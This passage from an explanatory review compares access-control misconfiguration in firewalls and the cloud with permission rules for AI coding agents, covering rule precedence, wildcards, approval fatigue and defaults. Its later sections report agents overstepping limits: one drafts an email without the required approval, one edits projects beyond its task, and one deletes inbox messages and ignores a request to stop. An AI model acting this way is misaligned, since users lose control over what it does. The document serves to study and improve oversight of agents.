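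Only eight incidents involved a faulty ACL (here, a router's ordered list of rules) or a faulty route map, a similar list for routing policy. The researchers classed all eight as slips. They report only that the operators made an error in writing the list, which could mean that the entries were in the wrong order.

Using this method to study access rules would require a different way of finding possible errors. About half of the origin misconfigurations lasted less than ten minutes. By contrast, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and permission misconfigurations in suppliers' cloud systems. A search for changes that disappear within a day would miss nearly all of those, and an administrator who gets an email eight months later may not remember why they made the change.

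### Asking administrators about their errors

For firewalls, the closest equivalent is *Don't Forget to Lock the Back Door!* (Czyz, Luckie and colleagues, 2016), which tested 520,000 servers and 25,000 routers over both versions of internet addressing, IPv4 and the newer IPv6. Many machines have an address of each kind, and a firewall rule for one doesn't necessarily cover the other. The study found several sensitive services that were more open over IPv6 than over IPv4.

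Eight of ten operators immediately changed their IPv6 rules to match their IPv4 rules, which suggests they hadn't wanted the difference. Their response doesn't explain how the difference arose. They may have thought the existing rules covered both kinds of address (a scope error), forgotten to add the second set (a slip), or not known that their machines had taken IPv6 addresses by default (an inherited setting).

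Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues ran a broader survey for *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* (2018). They interviewed six system operators by online chat and used the answers to write a questionnaire, which 221 current and former operators completed in the summer of 2017. It covered 12 types of error, including late software updates and weak passwords as well as faulty firewall rules and permissions.

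The respondents picked out factors that had contributed to errors they had come across:

- 79 percent chose lack of knowledge and 76 percent lack of experience.
- 77 percent chose sole responsibility, meaning that one person looked after a system alone.
- 73 percent chose insufficient quality assurance.
- 39 percent chose unqualified leadership and 31 percent financial decisions.

These figures are percentages of operators rather than of errors, so an operator who had seen one error due to ignorance and 99 due to typing would count once towards each factor. The figures also combine all 12 types of error, so lack of knowledge may matter more or less for firewalls than the 79 percent suggests.

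The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. Leadership and money were the most common complaints in the interviews, but few survey respondents chose them. Using defaults seldom came up in the interviews, but it was the most common system-related factor in the survey. Dietrich and colleagues suspect that people were uncomfortable discussing defaults because others see relying on them as a personal failure.

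One interviewee, whom the researchers call Konstantin, had misconfigured a firewall and exposed many internal hospital systems. He explained that he was fresh out of school, had "very little training" and had a manager who expected staff to work things out for themselves. After an incident, his organisation adopted a clear naming standard for firewall rules. His account doesn't include which rule he got wrong or what he thought it did.

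Another interviewee said that when someone sets up a new system, getting it to work usually matters more than finding every setting that would make it secure. He was speaking generally, but no other quoted operator came closer to describing someone deliberately granting more access than needed.

### Causes in published cases

*Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024) sorts 772 publicly described misconfigurations by root cause. In 259 of them, or 34 percent, someone had misunderstood what a setting meant. Of those, 112 produced no error message, so the person had little to alert them to the mistake.

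The cases concern software settings in general. Those involving access rules are mostly about rules that blocked needed access. In 70 cases, a firewall or another security policy stopped a program from reaching something it needed. The 34 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about permissions that are too loose, and it doesn't separate precedence errors from scope errors.

Some errors may begin when people try to make a system more secure. Among the Stack Exchange questions that Busch and colleagues read, those about finding, understanding and following security guidelines were more likely to describe a problem.

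Reports of individual incidents sometimes describe the fault in enough detail to suggest a cause. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) mentions an organisation that restricted access to a workbook in Tableau, a data analysis program, but not to the sheets inside it, so the public could still reach the underlying data. Someone who restricts a workbook may well assume that the restriction also covers its sheets, which would be a scope error. But an administrator who knew the sheets needed their own restrictions and forgot to set them would have left the same gap.

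Most public accounts give little explanation of what went wrong. Shen lists seven incidents from 2016 to 2019 caused by access control misconfigurations, including leaks of 24 million financial records at a company called Ascension and more than 119,000 personal IDs at FedEx. The list gives the date, the organisation and what leaked for each incident, but not the reason for the setting.

### Misconfiguration in Verizon's breach data

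The best-known figures on causes come from the annual breach report of Verizon, an American telecommunications company. The 2026 edition covers 22,624 breaches, mostly from the year to October 2025. Verizon classifies 1,750 of them, or 8 percent, as Miscellaneous Errors. That share was 12 percent in the 2025 edition and 25 percent in the 2024 edition.

That category includes misconfiguration, losing data, and sending data to the wrong person. Misconfiguration was among the three most common errors in 2026. Even if it made up half the category, it would account for only about 4 percent of all breaches.

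The share of breaches caused by misconfigurations can fall even if administrators make as many errors as before. If misconfigurations cause 100 of 1,000 breaches one year, and ransomware gangs cause another 1,000 the next year while nothing else changes, the share drops from 10 to 5 percent. Something like this may have happened in the 2026 data. Verizon reports that errors caused breaches "slightly more often than last year", presumably in absolute numbers, while intrusions by hackers rose from 53 to 61 percent of the total.

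The share also leaves out most wrong settings. Verizon counts a breach only if an unauthorised person is confirmed to have obtained data, so an open bucket that no outsider has looked at doesn't qualify. In an appendix to the report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue explains that someone must also have noticed and reported the breach. He warns readers not to treat a share of breaches as a probability. An error rate would have to be a share of all the settings that administrators made, including the correct ones.

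Verizon's figures don't show how often rule precedence causes misconfigurations. Verizon defines misconfiguration as putting a data store on the internet without appropriate access controls, which could describe someone who wrote no deny rule, someone whose deny rule another rule overrode, or someone who knew the data was open.

### Shares by cause

The next table lists the available figures for each of the five causes. The routing percentages are shares of the 1,156 confirmed errors. The survey column gives either a percentage of operators or a rank among the factors they chose. Empty cells mean that nobody measured the cause.

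| Cause | Routing errors (Mahajan and colleagues) | Software cases (*Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World*) | Operator survey (Dietrich and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence error | | | |
| Scope error | 4% | | |
| Other or unsorted misunderstanding | 37% | 34% | 79% (lack of knowledge) |
| Deliberate over-grant | | | |
| Slip | 29% | | fourth among personal factors |
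| Inherited setting | 4% | | first among system factors |

The extra row is needed because most of the evidence on misunderstandings doesn't fit the narrower causes. In the routing column, that row contains the operators who relied on their provider's filter. The 4 percent for scope errors represents the failed customer link, and the 4 percent for inherited settings represents the old configurations that came back. Both assignments are debatable. Router bugs and unexplained errors make up the rest of the column.

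The row for precedence is blank because none of these researchers had a category for precedence errors, so it doesn't show how common they are. An operator who expected the wrong rule to take precedence would be counted under slips, lack of knowledge or misinterpreted settings. Deliberate over-grants are missing for a similar reason. Even the study of access-denied problems didn't record whether administrators knew they were granting too much.

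### "Human error" and "carelessness"

Several labels in these sources are too broad to identify a cause. Verizon reports a "human element" in 62 percent of breaches, but errors of every kind account for only 8 percent. In many of the others, an attacker deceived someone who never wrote an access rule, for example with a fake email.

*MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in cybersecurity, links misconfiguration to lack of knowledge, misperception, fatigue, optimism, frustration and shame. These may all play a part, but they don't correspond to particular errors. A tired administrator, for example, might paste a rule in the wrong place, misread the name of a group, or put off narrowing a permission until the next day.

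The word "carelessness" is similarly ambiguous in the 2025 study of firewall rules for replies. A rule in the wrong position is still valid syntax, so its form doesn't show whether someone put it there by accident. The word is more reasonable in the study of 772 software cases, where it explains 69 percent of the syntax errors and refers to things like spelling and punctuation, which people rarely get wrong on purpose.

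Once administrators know which line let the traffic through, the error looks obvious, and carelessness may seem a more accurate explanation than a mistaken belief that a deny rule would take precedence. Carelessness may also be less embarrassing to admit, because experts make typing errors too.

Respondents to the operator survey underreported their own errors. When asked whether they had ever caused a security misconfiguration, 77 percent said yes, but 89 percent admitted to at least one when shown a list of specific errors. On average they admitted to 4.3 of the 12 types on the list but had come across 8.4. The gap was widest for plain breaches of good practice, such as weak passwords. Some gap is natural, since people also come across their colleagues' errors, but Dietrich and colleagues suspect that respondents also avoided thinking badly of themselves.

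Organisations have their own reasons to accept a simple explanation for a breach. After a breach that exposed the data of 143 million people, the credit agency Equifax blamed one employee for forgetting to install a software update. The update had been available for months, so it would be more useful to ask why nobody else noticed it was missing.

Many operators favour "blameless postmortems", reviews that look for the causes of an incident without assigning guilt. In the survey, 77 percent of respondents agreed that these reviews help uncover problems in company procedures. Freelancers were less enthusiastic, and Dietrich and colleagues suggest this is because freelancers are easy scapegoats when a client only pretends that a review is blameless.

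## What the evidence predicts for AI agent permissions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing its own actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending email. Someone has to decide which actions it may take without asking. For coding agents, which write and test software on a developer's machine, that person is often the developer, who writes rules much like a firewall's. If people make the same errors in these rules for the same reasons, the five explanations should predict what goes wrong.

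### How users limit an agent

Anthropic's Claude Code sorts its permission rules into allow, ask and deny lists. The rule `Bash(npm test *)` in the allow list lets the agent run a project's tests without a permission prompt. Bash is the tool that runs typed commands, and the asterisk stands for any text.

Users also make rules by answering prompts. When Claude Code wants to run `npm test`, the user can allow it once, refuse, hand such decisions to an automatic reviewer, or choose not to be asked again. The last choice saves a rule that allows every command beginning with `npm test` in that project, including in later sessions. In a sandbox, by contrast, the operating system restricts which files and network addresses a command can reach, however the agent words it.

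Rules can come from the organisation, the user, the project or the command line, so they often overlap. Four widely used agents settle the conflicts in three ways:

- Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match in that order decides, according to Anthropic. A deny at any level beats an allow at any other.
- Codex, made by OpenAI, applies the most restrictive matching rule. In OpenAI's *Rules* the order is forbidden, then prompt, then allow. These rules govern commands that run outside the sandbox.
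- OpenCode applies the last matching rule, according to OpenCode's *Permissions*. It puts the rules for a particular agent after the general ones, so an allow for one agent can override a general deny.
- Gemini CLI, made by Google, applies the matching rule with the highest number.

Google's *Policy engine* gives the formula for that number:

final priority = tier base + (rule priority / 1000)

A rule's score is its base, which is 4 for a user's rules and 5 for an administrator's, plus its priority (0 to 999) divided by 1,000. A user's highest-priority rule therefore scores 4.999, and an administrator's lowest-priority rule, at 5.000, overrides it.

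Claude Code and Codex both use deny-overrides, with "ask" ranking between deny and allow, but Claude Code has exceptions. In a list of files the agent may not read, `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks every file ending in `.env` except `sample.env`. If the user reverses the two lines, the exception has no effect. Turning on the sandbox normally cancels an ask rule that covers all commands, but not one that covers a particular command such as `git push`. In some setups, an extension the user has installed can approve an action that a deny rule refuses.

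### Denying a class of commands and allowing one

Suppose a user wants to keep an agent out of the company's AWS account but let it list the S3 buckets. The user denies `aws *` and allows `aws s3 ls`. Both rules match when the agent tries to list the buckets:

| Precedence | Deny written first | Allow written first |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides (Claude Code, Codex) | blocked | blocked |
| First match (most router ACLs) | blocked | runs |
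| Last match (OpenCode) | runs | blocked |
| Highest number (Gemini CLI) | depends on the numbers | depends on the numbers |

Many users would probably expect the command to run in every case, because in ordinary speech "don't touch AWS, but you can list the buckets" is a rule with an exception. The Windows file-permission experiment gives this some support, since students who had to make an exception to a group's deny succeeded far more often when the more specific rule took precedence. But that experiment involved files, and it measured whether students succeeded, not what they expected. An experienced AWS administrator might well expect the block, since AWS permission policies work that way.

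Anthropic's wording may have added to the confusion. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic wrote that "the first matching rule wins", which someone used to routers could take to mean the first rule in the file. The current version has almost the same example as the one above and adds that "an allow rule can't carve an exception out of a deny rule". Anthropic doesn't explain the change, but companies seldom add such a sentence unless readers have been getting it wrong.

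Changing the deny rule to an ask rule doesn't help in Claude Code, because ask rules also override allow rules. The agent would stop for approval every time it listed the buckets. The user has to delete the broad rule. In Manual mode, the listing then runs without a prompt, but most other AWS commands still bring one up. A user in a hurry might instead allow `aws *` and give the agent access to the whole account.

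The same misjudgement is more dangerous in OpenCode. A user who denies `git push *` and then allows `git *` further down lets the agent publish code, because OpenCode applies the later rule. Anyone who learned to write rules for Claude Code would expect the deny rule to apply.

### Five predictions

Each explanation of firewall and cloud errors leads to a prediction about agents that researchers could check:

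| Explanation | Prediction for agent permissions | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule sets outgrow their managers | the share of wrong rules rises with the number of rules and levels | the share stays flat as rule sets grow |
| People misjudge which rule wins | users write exceptions that have no effect | users shown two overlapping rules can say what will happen |
| People misread what a permission covers | wildcards and saved approvals cover more than users think | users can say which commands a rule covers |
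| People knowingly grant too much | users approve more, and more broadly, after repeated interruptions | approvals don't change with the number of prompts |
| Defaults settle the outcome | most users keep the starting settings | users of strict and loose products end up with similar permissions |

### More rules and more levels

Nobody has compared error rates in small and large sets of agent rules. The nearest evidence on the size of these sets comes from CLAUDE.md files, in which developers give Claude Code instructions in plain English. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) used a language model to pick out security rules in 481 of these files and found 870 rules in 201 projects. Among projects with any security rules, the median number was two and the maximum was 78. These are instructions and not permission rules, but they suggest that a typical developer writes far fewer rules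 than the 79 in the median Check Point firewall.

Saved approvals can make the actual permission lists longer. When a user approves one chained command, Claude Code may save up to five rules, which the user may never look at again.

Policy levels can cause trouble even in a tiny rule set. Google warns that Gemini CLI currently ignores policies stored in a project's own folder, so a team that puts a single deny rule there gets no protection from it.

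*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that published configuration files record what developers let their agents do, and proposes using them to compare projects that supervise agents closely with those that don't. These files could also show whether larger files contain more errors. The sample would be skewed, however, because someone who keeps the defaults needs no file, and Claude Code saves "don't ask again" rules in a local file that developers don't normally publish.

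### Exceptions that have no effect

Nobody has measured how often people make precedence errors in agent permissions. In the user studies so far, people answered prompts or chose between simple options, which requires little thought about which of two conflicting rules applies.

The error should be easier to find in agents with deny-overrides than on a first-match firewall, where many conflicting pairs of rules are sensible exceptions. In Claude Code or Codex, a narrow allow rule covered by a broad deny rule never has any effect, and there is little reason to write one on purpose. Researchers could search published permission files for such pairs and ask the people who wrote them what they expected.

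Some of the pairs would have other explanations. The user may have saved the allow from a prompt months before adding the deny, or may have added the deny to suspend the allow temporarily. An organisation may also have set its deny to overrule what individual users allow. Pairs that one person wrote in one file at the same time would be the best evidence.

The search would work less well for OpenCode, where a broad deny followed by a narrow allow is the correct way to write an exception. Researchers would instead look for a narrow deny followed by a broad allow. The allow overrides the deny, so the deny has no effect, just as the misplaced rule failed to block the MyDoom port.

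### Wildcards, labels and other misreadings

The manuals contain many rules that allow more than they seem to. A developer might write `Bash(git * main)` to let Claude Code switch to or merge the main version of a project, but the asterisk also covers every other git operation and an option that makes git run a different program. Claude Code warns about this kind of rule when it starts. `Bash(devbox run *)` looks like permission to use one development tool, but that tool runs whatever command comes after it, including one that deletes the whole folder. A harmless example comes from OpenCode, where choosing "Allow always" for `git status --short` may save a rule that allows all `git status` commands.

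A deny rule that covers too little is harder to notice, because nothing stops working. If a user puts `Read(/secrets/**)` in their personal Claude Code settings, the rule protects a folder inside Claude Code's own settings directory, not the project's `secrets` folder. In Codex's network rules, described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, `*.example.com` covers `api.example.com` but not `example.com`, so a user who allows all public sites and denies `*.example.com` leaves `example.com` open.

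These examples show that people could misread a rule, but they don't show how many do. However, researchers have documented a few cases in which a permission covered more than expected. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking and explained that it had inferred permission from their request. Like "Authenticated Users" in S3, the label suggests a tighter limit than the setting provides.

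For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The interviewee may have known how far the permission reached and trusted the agent to stay within the task. If so, they deliberately granted more access than the task needed and misjudged how the agent would behave.

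Many approval prompts give users little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that an uninformative prompt had contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so a user who reads the command correctly still doesn't know what they are approving.

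### Rules that only the model reads

Some users may mistake an instruction for a permission rule. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an incident in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but no ask rule enforced the instruction. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

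Yan's study of CLAUDE.md files measured how often this gap could arise. Two security practitioners checked a sample of 180 instructions against Claude Code's documented controls. By the strictest standard, only 4.4 percent of the security rules (margin of error 2.6 to 6.7 percent) had a built-in control that could enforce the whole rule. By a looser standard, about 14 percent did. A deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials", but no built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because permission rules don't check file contents for secrets.

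The figure is not an error rate, because Yan counted whether a control existed, not whether the developer had switched it on, and a team may enforce the rule with other software. The search also missed about a third of the security rules in the files. Most importantly, nobody asked the developers whether they thought Claude Code would enforce what they wrote. Some surely knew it was only advice. But nothing in the file shows which rules have a matching control, so a developer who wrongly believes a rule is enforced can go on believing it.

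Written instructions have no fixed precedence either. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents the same 278-word file of rules and a set of small programming tasks. Two of the rules clashed on those tasks, and three agents followed the task while one followed the rule. This shows that a user can't look up which of two written instructions will take precedence, as they can with two permission rules, though one file is too little to rank the agents.

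### Approval after repeated interruptions

Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts, which Salerno and colleagues cite as evidence of approval fatigue. The rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests may deserve approval.

Yan's other study, of permission policies, helps to put the figure in context. It involved 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action approved 94.1 percent of the necessary ones and 40.3 percent of the others. If only one request in 50 went beyond the task, people who behaved like this would approve

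0.98 × 94.1 + 0.02 × 40.3 = 93.0 percent

So the Claude Code figure could equally come from users who refuse most of the bad requests or from users who click "yes" without reading. Readers could tell which only if Anthropic published the approval rate for requests that users should have refused.

Users' own reports fit the prediction better. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about prompts, 47.7 percent believed they read the prompts carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee noticed that the agent kept asking for similar permissions and said, "after that, I stopped caring". The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

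*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 agent users, of whom only three read permission prompts carefully and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" to get rid of them. Those 13 knew they were granting more than the current request, so this is the clearest evidence of deliberate over-granting in any of the agent studies. When a tool made limited permissions easy to choose, the people in the study gave them 46.3 percent of the time, 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. People who grant too much to save effort may therefore choose narrower permissions without persuasion if doing so takes no more effort.

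The reports of mishandled files support the same conclusion, since automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 cases. Some users switch on a "YOLO mode" that allows every action, accepting the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. However, people who use this mode without trouble don't file reports, so the 80 cases don't show how risky it is.

Indirect evidence suggests that people approve more of agents' requests as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had written. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Reviewers may have become less careful or learned which agents to trust, or the code may have improved. Reviewing code also takes longer than answering a permission prompt, so the trend may not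 apply to prompts.

Only Yan's experiment varied the number of prompts, and it gave the opposite result. A second group saw only the actions that a language model had referred to them. A third group first chose allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Decided every action | Model reviewed actions first | Set rules first |
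|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unnecessary actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unnecessary actions carried out | 40% | 46% | 60% |

The first group approved the least, whereas it should have approved the most if interruptions make people careless. But 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, since working developers can face hundreds. Yan also assigned some of the later recruits only to the third group, so the comparison isn't fully random.

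The third group's rules did little to help. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant made a request. They then approved most of the unnecessary actions they saw. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 by clicking, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Misjudged precedence and permissions that covered more than the user thought therefore did not cause most of the excess.

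It is less certain whether these approvals were mistakes. The prompts described each action in plain language, but participants had to notice for themselves that it went beyond the task. They may also have wanted some of the extra help. All 31 people in the third group who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, as did 30 of the 34 in the first group. Excluding that action, the approval rates are 61 and 32 percent, so the gap remains.

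### Who keeps the default

OpenCode and Gemini CLI have very different default permissions. OpenCode asks before an agent reads certain files that often hold passwords, but it allows every other action without asking, including edits to files outside the project. Gemini CLI asks before it writes a file or runs a command. If most people keep the defaults, OpenCode agents should do far more without asking than Gemini CLI agents, even though their users never decided to allow it.

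None of these companies has published the share of users who keep the default settings, a figure needed for the prediction. They could probably calculate it from their own usage data. A survey would be less reliable, since people may not remember whether they changed a setting.

The file incidents offer some evidence against the prediction. Users who turned on YOLO mode had switched away from a stricter default, as had the owners who opened S3 buckets that started out private. But these cases only show how some users of strict products got into trouble, since people whose agents were permissive from the start had no mode to turn on.

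Users can also inherit settings from other people or from their own earlier decisions. A developer who downloads a project may get its allow rules with it, though Claude Code lists them and asks the user to trust the folder before it applies them. Docker's *Permissions* warns that an agent's author can make "autonomous" its starting mode, so that new sessions run every action without asking. Michael and Roesner found that old sessions of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, kept their access to folders that users had once approved, and that users could not revoke this access within the app. Of 21 permission systems that researchers have proposed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, so a hasty approval could remain in force in the others.

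### How far the comparison with administrators holds

Most of the evidence on firewalls and cloud policies concerns professionals, but agent users include people like those in Yan's simulation, who may never have written an access rule. Beginners produced more firewall anomalies than experts in exercises, which suggests that these users' inexperience will make errors more common. Training doesn't guarantee understanding either. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73 percent of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the people the researchers interviewed at length described partial or no understanding.

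Agents also have a much wider range of actions than a firewall. An administrator can in principle work out every packet that a firewall rule covers, but nobody can list every command an agent might write. Broad categories such as "delete something" avoid this difficulty, but then software has to decide which actions belong in them. Yan built a tool that uses a language model to sort actions into categories and tested it on 120 functions that agents can call. When a user's rule was "never", the tool failed to stop 14 percent of the functions in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others, so a rule can fail even when the user understands it perfectly.

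The most important difference between firewalls and AI agents is probably that an agent can ask the user. A firewall must accept or refuse each packet by itself, so an error in its rules takes effect at once and may last for years. An agent that finds no matching rule can often stop and ask, which gives the user a chance to catch the error. Asking also moves much of the risk from writing rules to answering prompts. Research on hurried administrators who grant whatever makes an error message go away is therefore likely a better guide to agent users than research on the order of firewall rules. This is less true for agents that don't ask by default, such as OpenCode, where a misplaced rule can silently allow an action.

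Agents can also give users information that a firewall doesn't. In Codex, a rule can include examples of commands it should and shouldn't match, which Codex checks when it loads the file. Codex also has a command that shows which rules apply to a given action and which decision wins. Gemini CLI can attach an explanation to a refusal. An agent could also ask the user about a case where two rules conflict, as the Clarify prototype does for routing policies. After refusing to list the buckets, for example, it could name the deny rule responsible and ask whether the user meant to block that command too. This should work well for failed exceptions, because the user is waiting for the result and has a reason to read the message. It would be much less useful to someone who has stopped reading prompts.
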